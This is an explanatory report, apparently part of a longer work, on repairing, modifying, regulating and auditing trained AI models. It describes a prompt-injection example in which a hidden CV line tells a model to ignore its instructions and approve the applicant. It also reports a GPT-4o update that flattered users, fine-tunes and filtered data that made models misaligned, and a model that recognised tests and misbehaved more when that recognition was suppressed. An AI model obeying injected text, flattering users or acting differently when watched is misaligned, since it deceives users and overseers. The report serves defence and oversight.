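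Researchers tested six models, each with a request to forget 50 works. When they used a search tool to choose the passages to forget, the models' ability to reproduce the requested works fell by only about a fifth, and their ability to reproduce other works fell slightly more. When the researchers supplied the exact text, reproduction of the requested works fell by 99.4%, but reproduction of the others also fell by 86.3%. One model also lost 37.6 points on a reasoning test. A different unlearning algorithm largely avoided this kind of loss but reduced reproduction of the other works by about as much.

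A model may pass every test while the system around it still holds the data. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* and conclude that testing the model alone cannot establish that data has been removed. For example, the misprinted document might still be in a database that the chatbot searches, or a later update might bring back its influence.

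Developers may be able to build models that are easier to repair. In 2026 Anthropic described a method that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules, which a developer can switch off. This could help with subjects that the developer chose before training, but not with a misprint that nobody had noticed.

### Retraining, rollback and withdrawal

Deleting the misprinted document and training again is the surest way to remove its influence, but the developer has to pay for another full training run. Every weight changes, so the developer also has to test the whole model again. The fault may still remain if other documents repeat the misprint or if the new training data includes text generated by the old model.

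A model may even pick up a fault from text that appears to have none. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

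If an earlier version of the model lacks the fault, the developer can bring it back. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after releasing an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

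The release began on a Thursday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and also removed any improvements in the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A rollback would not fix the painkiller error if the misprint was in the original pre-training data, since every earlier version would have the same fault. The developer could then withdraw the model and offer a different one. That would remove the fault from the service, but the replacement will have other faults. Neither a rollback nor a withdrawal affects copies of the weights that other people have downloaded.

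| Remedy | What changes | Main cost | Possible side effects | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text sent with each request | A little writing and slightly longer requests | Other answers in the same product | Ask many versions of the question |
| Output filter | Code or a second model around the main one | Building and running the filter | Blocked answers that were harmless | Run test cases, and read the rule if a person wrote it |
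| Stored correction | Text that the system retrieves | Slower answers | Errors when it retrieves the wrong text | Inspect the store and test the answers |
| Fine-tuning | Many or all weights, or an added set | Examples and testing, with little computing | Changed behaviour elsewhere | Test widely, especially near the new training data |
| Direct editing | Selected weights | Some computing for each edit | Damage that grows with repeated edits | Test the fact, its consequences and unrelated questions |
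| Unlearning | Usually many weights | Finding the data to forget | Loss of related material or general ability | Compare with a retrained model, if one exists |
| Retraining | All weights | A full training run | Any behaviour may change | Repeat every test |
| Rollback or withdrawal | The model that users receive | Lost improvements or a lost service | Faults in the older or replacement model | Use its past record and new tests |

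### Prompt injection

Some faults may be impossible to repair completely inside the model. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the Centre published in December 2025. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and a badly written website passes it to the database, which carries it out. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types as data.

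Prompt injection looks similar. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to judge CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens and uses it to predict the next token. Nothing in this process separates commands from data. Developers can label the parts and train the model to prioritize the real instructions, but this only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

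A low attack success rate may not be enough protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If 1 attempt in 1,000 works and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

David C therefore recommends designing the system on the assumption that someone will fool the model. A model reading email from strangers, for instance, should have no access to tools that a stranger could not use. He advises against using a language model at all where the remaining risk is too great. He says there is a good chance the problem will never be properly fixed, though his argument leaves open the possibility that a future model could separate instructions from data. It still explains why a regulator should not expect a patch for current models.

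### How much better ordinary software is

Ordinary software is fragile too. A change in one part of a large program often breaks another, and known flaws persist when people don't apply the fix. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that SQL injection, discovered in the 1990s, still led to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government in the 2010s. OpenAI also followed ordinary software practice in responding to the flattery problem, with monitoring, a temporary fix, a rollback and a public account of the causes. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared that account to a good report on a service outage.

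Developers can also make real patches to the system around a model. The painkiller chatbot's developer could keep the correct doses in a checked table and write code that copies the figure into the answer, so that the model never supplies the number. A programmer can read and test that code, and the weights do not change. This is probably the best repair, provided that the code recognises every question about doses.

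Checking a dose against a table works because someone can write down the right dose beforehand. No comparable table would have stopped GPT-4o from flattering people, because whether praise is excessive depends on what the user has said and done. Restrictions on the system can also make it less useful. A programmer who changes fragile code can trace which parts of the program use the changed line, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model can only estimate where the effects will appear and then test.

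### Orders to correct a fault or delete data

A regulator who orders a developer to correct a model would do better to specify a result than a method. The order could set a maximum rate of wrong doses and limit how much the model's other answers may get worse. Given what Dubiński and colleagues found, it should also require the developer to test the model on prompts that resemble the new training data, and to repeat the tests after later updates.

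Strict limits on error rates require a lot of testing. If a tester asks *N* randomly chosen questions and finds no wrong answer, the true error rate is below about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. Showing that a chatbot gives the wrong dose less than once in 10,000 answers would therefore take about 30,000 questions without a mistake. The result would apply only to questions like the ones in the test. While testing continues, the regulator could require a temporary filter or a rollback within days.

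Deletion orders are harder to frame because "delete" can mean several things. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes avoided the problem by ordering companies to destroy whole models. Mintz (2024) traces this remedy, known as algorithmic disgorgement, to a 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica over data from Facebook users. A 2021 settlement gave Everalbum ninety days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with illegally collected user data.

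An order of this kind is clear, and an inspector can check compliance by looking at the company's files. It is also severe, because complex models may have taken years and millions of dollars to develop, as Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out. If the Everalbum wording were applied literally to a foundation model, a company could have to destroy a model that cost tens of millions of dollars because of one unlawfully collected document.

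The FTC may now be less willing to order deletion. Law360 reports that deletion was a common remedy under former chair Lina Khan, but that a later settlement with OkCupid and Match Group Americas did not require them to delete any data. The commission has also set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*.

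A regulator who doesn't want to order a model destroyed needs to decide what deleting the data should achieve. If a chatbot reveals someone's home address, removing the address from the company's databases and blocking it in answers may prevent most of the harm, and testers can check both. If a company has gained an unfair advantage by training on data it had no right to use, blocking a few answers leaves the advantage in place, and no existing test can show that unlearning has removed it. The regulator could instead require the company to leave the data out of its next full training run, but the order would also have to cover any model already in training, as GPT-5.5 was when OpenAI found the source of the goblins.

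## When a modified model counts as a new one

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's weights in five major updates but kept the name. Under the EU's AI Act, whether a modified model is still the same model is a legal question. The Act places most duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the model or system, but anyone else who changes it enough also becomes a provider. A high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Regulators therefore need to know which later changes require a new assessment.

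### Versions of programs and versions of models

Programmers usually keep source code in a version control system, which records every changed line, who changed it and often why. For the written spam filter, the record of the museum repair would show a new line 1 and no changes to lines 2 and 3. Publishers number versions as they like, so version 2.0 may differ very little from version 1.9, but anyone with the code can see what changed.

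A developer can number a model's versions too, and a computer can quickly check whether two files of weights are identical. But if they aren't, the check shows little about how differently the models behave. When the programmer first retrained the learned filter with the museum message, both weights changed, but all five messages stayed in the same folders. The second retraining changed both weights again and moved the museum message to the inbox. A person can work out by hand which retraining changed the sorting when there are only two weights, but with billions, someone has to run both models and compare their answers.

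Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights. Averaging the original learned filter with the corrected one gives weights of 0.165 and 0.3725, so the museum message scores about 0.54 and goes back to the spam folder. A programmer who merges two versions of source code can trace each line to one version or the other, but each averaged weight comes partly from both filters. In distillation, a new model learns from another model's answers and may behave much like it while sharing none of its weights. Giving a chatbot access to a company's email leaves the weights unchanged but lets the system do far more.

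### The one-third rule

The AI Act's recitals say that fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not say how much fine-tuning that takes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the answer depends on who makes the change. If the original provider makes it, everything after the start of the large pre-training run counts as part of the same model. Updates to GPT-4o that started from the same pre-training run would therefore all count as one model, which OpenAI would have to keep documenting and assessing.

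A downstream modifier, meaning a person or firm that changes a model someone else trained, becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the line is

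(3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ FLOP

At the rates used earlier for the Llama run, that much computation costs about $14 million. If the model has 300 billion parameters, its developer trained it on about 17 trillion tokens, and a modifier who retrains all the weights would need about 5.6 trillion more to reach the line. The number of parameters cancels out:

(6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

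In such cases, the test is effectively whether the modifier has trained on more than a third as much data as the original developer. The Commission made the threshold relative to treat small and large models alike.

A much smaller modification can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples. If each had 500 tokens, the same fine-tuning on this model would take

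6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁶) = 5.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is less than four hours on one chip, or about $8, and nearly two million times less compute than the threshold. Yet this kind of fine-tuning made GPT-4o give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so the calculation is rough, but no plausible size would bring the experiment near a third of the original compute.

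The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative, so the European Commission could argue that a dangerous fine-tune below it still makes a significant difference to systemic risk. However, the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed a third. The guidelines also expressly allow exceptions to the threshold for counting a model as general-purpose, but they mention none for the one-third figure.

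The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. The insecure-code experiment suggests that the effects of a tiny modification can be just as hard to foresee. But most fine-tuning is harmless, and a much lower threshold would impose a model developer's paperwork on many small firms. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and expects more to reach it as modifiers use more compute.

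Modifiers may not know how much compute the original developer used, since several leading companies keep it secret. If they cannot estimate it either, the line becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. In the example above, the line is three times lower for a modifier who lacks the original figure than for one who has it, so a customer could become a provider because the developer kept that figure secret.

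The new provider's duties on documentation, copyright and training data cover only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

The guidelines also explain how to count cumulative compute for models built from other models. A developer who merges models must include the compute used to produce all the combined weights. A developer who distils a model can leave out the compute used to train the parent model, but must include the compute used to generate any training data that is not public. A distilled model can therefore have a much lower official total than its parent.

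### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems. A change to a system already on the market is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The system then needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

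*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies this definition to the example of a shop chain that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department then uses it to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that evaluates applicants from videos. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification.

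Smaller changes are harder to classify. The chain might use the system for all its vacancies, or retrain it regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy for different groups of people. The chain might also lower the cut-off for the shortlist on a settings page, without changing the code or the training data. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one. Each of these could change the risk to applicants, and none is clearly inside or outside the definition. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

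### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can settle some of these cases in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

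In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for carrying them out, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model every six months on new scans, and to release each version only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. The company can set this minimum even though it cannot predict the new weights. The plan would not allow the company to start selling the software for detecting tumours, because that would be a new intended use.

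The AI Act applies the same idea when it excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose to have a wide range of changes assessed at the start, which takes more work then but leaves less reassessment for them and their customers later.

A plan for one product may miss effects on others. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and another vendor's system to alert staff if a patient gets worse afterwards. The alarm system uses looser limits for patients with low risk scores, to avoid too many false alarms. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer data, under an approved plan, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's developer tested it with the old scores, so it may now work less well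 even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification by itself, and the law does not make clear who should check the combination.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the definition of substantial modification unchanged. It also didn't affect the one-third rule, because that rule is in the Commission's guidelines, not the Act.

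The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They also spell out what the original provider must do for a company that takes over as provider of a modified system. The original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing, or risk a fine. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

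The Act already had an exemption for old systems, and the amendments moved its cut-off date and clarified its scope. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The Act's recitals treat such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, and its vendor would have a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that made the tool fairer. If the vendor never carried out a conformity assessment, there is also no list of planned changes to compare a new version with.

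### The boundary between model and system

The one-third rule covers models and the substantial-modification rule covers systems, so a company that changes an AI product must first work out whether it has changed the model or the system. Sun and colleagues trace much of the difficulty in telling them apart to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions influenced the AI Act and many technical standards.

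In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the world outside the system, with a separate part called the "operational logic" turning inputs into outputs. In 2022 it relabelled the operational logic in its diagram as the "AI model", but the text still described a model as a representation. By 2024 a single OECD document described a model as a component of a system, a representation and a function from inputs to outputs, among other things. The OECD said it had deliberately not addressed liability in its definition of an AI system, yet the EU adopted similar wording in a law that has to assign duties.

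Sun and colleagues define a model as trained weights plus architecture. They propose defining an AI system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any other parts. These definitions settle many cases. For example, giving a chatbot access to email changes the system but not the model. They suggest the Commission could add the definitions to its guidelines without amending the Act.

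Two cases show why the boundary between a model and the system built around it matters. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used in training, then allowed it back after OpenAI gave users more information. That remedy changed the service, but the model may still have contained the data. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the underlying model's developer, because parts of their own system had led the model to produce the material.

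The proposed definitions don't settle how large a change must be to create a new model, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They can also treat changes with the same effect differently. For example, a company could make a chatbot give reckless medical advice with an adapter or with a paragraph in the system prompt, but only the adapter would count as modifying the model.

### Compute, behaviour and intended use

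Tests based on compute, behaviour and intended use would classify the same changes differently.

| Change | Compute | Behaviour | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the example model on 6,000 insecure programs | Same model | New model, if testers ask the right questions | No change |
| Training it on 6 trillion more tokens of similar text | New model | Possibly the same model | No change |
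| Building a tool to rank job applicants on the unchanged model | Same model | Same model | New high-risk system |
| Lowering the shortlist cut-off in that tool | Same model | Same model, but a different shortlist | Probably no change |

The compute used for a modification is the easiest criterion to apply, because a modifier can estimate it before starting and a regulator can check it from records. But it doesn't predict the effects of small modifications well, and these are by far the most common kind.

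In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) studied how to measure changes in behaviour. Testers can compare the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, but the two methods may give different results. For example, if both models get 80 out of 100 questions right but miss different ones, their scores match even though one is right and the other wrong on 40 questions. The study also considers indirect measures, such as the compute and data used in the modification. The European Commission (2025) says this research informed its guidelines, which use the indirect approach.

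A behaviour test would come closer to what regulators care about, but it needs a threshold for how much change is too much, and it can miss changes that appear only in unusual conditions, such as the requests for Python code that Dubiński and colleagues used. Testing may also cost far more than an $8 fine-tune. Regulators could reasonably compromise by keeping the compute threshold for the full set of duties and requiring anyone who releases a modified version of a model with high-risk capabilities to repeat a short set of safety tests, whatever the modification cost.

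Intended use works well for a product with a single purpose, which the provider has documented. It works less well for a general-purpose assistant, which has no initial conformity assessment as a baseline. A company that builds a recruitment tool on such an assistant clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds it less clear what happens if HR staff merely ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. If the assistant can also plan and use tools, it might begin sorting applicants as part of a larger task, even though nobody deployed it for hiring. The Act assigns responsibility to whoever changes the intended purpose, but it is hard to say that anyone has changed it in that case.

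## How a trained model can be audited

Conformity assessments, change control plans and orders to correct a fault all require someone to check a model. Engineers have stricter checks for ordinary software than the unit tests for the spam filter, and they use the strictest on programs whose failure could kill people. Aviation is a good case because its regulators have spent several years working out which of these methods still work on a neural network.

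### How engineers check aircraft software

Aviation authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada approve aircraft software mainly under DO-178C, a standard completed in 2011. The developer works out the worst effect a failure could have. That effect determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must cover |
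|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | Every decision |
| C | A much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

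At Level A, someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives.

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that DO-178 requires engineers to trace every line of code to a requirement, and every requirement to code. This shows that each line has a purpose and that nobody has forgotten a requirement. Reviewers read the requirements and the code, and testers write tests from the requirements. In the written spam filter, line 2 traces to the rule about two or more links, and message B tests it.

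Coverage measures show how much of the code the tests have run. Statement coverage means that every instruction has run at least once, and decision coverage means that every yes-or-no decision has gone both ways. The Level A measure also requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. Line 1 of the filter has two conditions, the word "free" and a link. Message A meets both, so line 1 marks it as spam. Message C has "free" but no link, and message D has a link but no "free", so line 1 lets both through. These three messages show that each condition can change the decision by itself, and with message B they satisfy all the coverage measures for the whole filter.

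Coverage can't reveal a mistake in the specification, so the filter still put the museum message in the spam folder. Coverage is better at finding code that doesn't serve any requirement, since tests written from the requirements will probably never run that code.

For some programs, engineers can prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, though someone still has to state the right property.

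### Full coverage from a single test

Code coverage provides almost no information about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the artificial neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage.

The learned spam filter has one decision, so it needs two tests to cover both outcomes. Messages A and D do this and run every line. If training had produced weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.23 and 0.42, messages A and D would still go to the right folders, and coverage would still be complete. But the lunch invitation would score 0.9 and go to spam, and "Cheap pills" would score 0.2 and go to the inbox.

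*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines which DO-178C objectives a neural network could meet. Planning, version records, quality assurance and testing against written requirements work as before. Tracing to requirements fails for the weights, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

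DO-178C has a category for data files that change what a program does without changing its code, such as configuration tables. Some of Manheim's critics compared weights to these files. However, the standard requires the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that practical for a small table but impossible for a large network, so classifying weights this way would not get them approved.

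| Check | Program that people wrote | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Version records and quality assurance | Works | Works in the same way |
| Tests written from requirements | Works | Works for requirements that someone has written down |
| Tracing and review | Works, though slowly | Works for the inference code but not for the weights |
| Code coverage | Shows what the tests missed | Nearly always complete, so it shows little |
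| Formal proof | Possible for some properties | Possible for some properties of small networks |

We can easily prove that adding a link never moves a message out of the learned filter's spam folder, because w₂ is positive and so a link can only raise the message's score. Researchers have proved more complicated properties of small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. For a chatbot, the first obstacle to a proof is that nobody can write "gives good medical advice" as a formula.

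Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless found a way to approve a network at Level D under the existing standard. They treat the trained network as a detailed design from which programmers write code. Level D sets no objectives for detailed designs, so the developer need not trace the weights to anything. The method would fail at Level C, which demands more.

Collins Aerospace has taken a real network through the American system at this level. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests altitudes to pilots, using a compact network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Collins chose this function partly because the pilot can ignore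 a bad suggestion.

### Learning assurance

More critical uses need something to replace tracing and code coverage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement learning assurance. Its March 2024 concept paper defines this as systematic work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The developer must also show that the model meets its requirements, works despite small disturbances and performs well on data it was not trained on.

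For example, the developer of a camera system that finds runways first defines the conditions in which it must work, such as the types of runway, the weather and the light, and shows that the images cover them. The developer uses some images for training and keeps others for the final test. Records must allow an engineer to trace each version of the model to the images and training run that produced it. The developer must also quantify how much worse the model might do on new images. Finally, engineers check that the model behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer as it did on the machines used to train it.

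Auditors trace a trained model's behavior to its data rather than to lines of code. An engineer investigating why a model missed a runway can find out whether the training images included snow, but still can't say what a particular weight is for. When developers can't fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures around it.

EASA does not yet treat learning assurance as a full substitute. In its 2024 paper, EASA says it will initially refuse networks at Levels A and B. A developer also can't justify a lower level for a network by arguing that it is only one part of a larger system.

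The industry is writing a standard to supply the details, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition is limited to Level C and below, and to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. One slide says that "once deployed, an ML model is software", and that the model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Yet the committee is writing a new standard because DO-178C does not cover how the model is made. The new rules govern the data and training, while ordinary rules govern the code that runs the network. This division fits Demski's picture of technologies in layers better than it fits the title of Manheim's first essay.

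According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft standard concentrates on how developers work and pays too little attention to the finished model. The FAA wants evidence about the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The objection is fair, since a careful process can still produce a bad model. But evidence about the finished model comes largely from tests, which also have limits.

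None of these replacements is final. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published a new draft of its concept paper, extended to cover systems that learn by trial and error and operations with no human present. A US government-library report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), concludes that assurance and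 certification need significant advances before AI can be used safely in such systems.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a tester asks the painkiller chatbot 3,000 questions and finds no wrong dose. If the chatbot fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

When *p* is 0.001, a chatbot gives one wrong dose in 1,000 answers and has about a 5% chance of passing the test. A worse chatbot would pass less often. The 3/*N* rule for 95% confidence is based on this calculation, and here it gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the error rate. An error rate at that limit would still mean about 1,000 wrong doses in a million uses.

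A single failure would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%. The developer might then fine-tune the chatbot until it answers the failed question correctly and run the same 3,000 questions again. A second run with no failures would be much weaker evidence than a first run with none, because the developer has adjusted the model to the test. The fine-tuning may also have changed other answers, so the tester needs new questions.

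The calculation works only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 questions are not in English, but 20% of real users write in other languages. Thirty correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% in those languages. Even if the chatbot never fails in English, its overall failure rate could then be 1.9%, or 19,000 wrong doses in a million uses.

The trials must also be independent. If a tester asks 30 questions in 100 wordings each, and the wording never changes whether the chatbot answers correctly, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 30. Attackers also break the independence assumption, because they look for inputs that fail instead of choosing inputs at random.

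Testers of a written program can use its code to decide what to test. If 5% of users reach an unusual branch, testers who have seen that branch can easily include a test that represents those users. NIST warns that testers may find it hard to decide what to test, and this problem is worse for a chatbot because its inference code has no branch for dosage questions or for Portuguese.

### What auditors can see

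The tests an outside auditor can run depend on what the developer lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the main kinds of access. The learned spam filter shows what each kind adds.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it reveals about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own inputs | The museum message goes to spam |
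| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | The message scores 0.65, well above the 0.5 line |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, with the ability to fine-tune | A message with "free" three times and no links would also go to spam, because 3 × 0.23 = 0.69 |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, records and the developer's own test results | No innocent training message had both "free" and a link |

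An auditor who has the weights can predict that three uses of "free" will cause the mistake before anyone writes such a message. In a large model nobody can do this by hand, but a program can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use that to search for inputs that cause failures. The auditor can also fine-tune the model. If a little training restores a dangerous ability that the model had seemed to lack, the auditor knows that the earlier refusals were hiding it.

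Black-box access can also mislead an auditor, because a product's answers alone don't show whether the model behaved well or an output filter caught its mistake. The difference matters if another company can buy the same model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit. Such access gives evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model, carries less risk than stronger access, and lets the auditor query the system as often as needed. These are good reasons to require at least black-box access, but the paper leaves open when an auditor needs more.

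Casper and colleagues report that Google took a firmer position in 2021 while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, saying there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. A neural network's inference code is indeed one of the least informative things an auditor could read, but that is a reason to ask for the weights and training records as well.

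Developers reasonably fear that someone will steal the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room or under contracts like those used in other industries. With open weights, outsiders can run many of these analyses without the developer's permission.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training, although developers say this information matters for their confidence in their own safeguards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance tied to the auditor's access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) has its own scale of access and says leading companies could clearly provide the middle level today. White-box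 access has worked well on openly available models, but the paper says outside evaluators have not yet tried it on closed ones.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation". In any such law, the kind of access auditors get matters as much as the audit requirement itself. A finding of no serious problems is stronger evidence if the auditor studied the weights and training data than if the auditor only queried the model for a week.

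### Lists of ingredients

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a company can search its lists to find which of its products contain the component. Lai and Spring wanted such lists to include AI models and their data.

Sheh and Geappen report that two common formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for a model's training datasets, their origin and licences, and checks that nobody has altered the files. CISA has a community group working on the subject. A British project, TAIBOM, aims to cover everything from training data to results, though in late 2025 it covered only a single neural network.

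Sheh and Geappen compare a bill of materials to the ingredients list on a food packet, and a model card to the nutrition label, because it describes the model's performance and intended uses. A bill of materials makes recalls possible. If a publisher announced that a medical handbook had misprinted a painkiller dose, a hospital could find out which of its products contained a model trained on that handbook.

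The list would not show whether the model had learned the misprint. A flawed software component puts the same faulty code in every product that includes it, even if some never run it, but the effect of a flawed document depends on the rest of the training data, where a hundred correct sources may outweigh it. And if the list describes a dataset only as coming from the public web, the hospital can't tell whether the handbook was in it.

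### How far interpretability helps

Interpretability research could give auditors something closer to code review. An auditor with white-box access might find the internal activity behind a bad answer, strengthen or suppress it, and see whether the answer changes. This test gives better evidence about the cause than the model's own explanation, which may not describe how it reached the answer.

So far, examining a model's features helps more with answering specific questions than with showing that the model has no problems. If Amodei is right that even a small model may have a billion features, an auditor who examined all 30 million that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would have seen at most about 3% of the total. Auditors also have no agreed equivalent of code coverage, which shows how much of an ordinary program has been tested. An auditor can learn something useful by finding a feature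 for deception, but may also miss one by looking in the wrong place.

Aviation regulators use simpler methods for the same purpose. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most affected a vision system's output. A heatmap might reveal that a runway detector relies on the grass beside the runway. An engineer could then test the detector on runways surrounded by sand.

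### Models that recognise tests

The calculation about 3,000 questions fails if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model said it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. An auditor with only black-box access could not have run that experiment.

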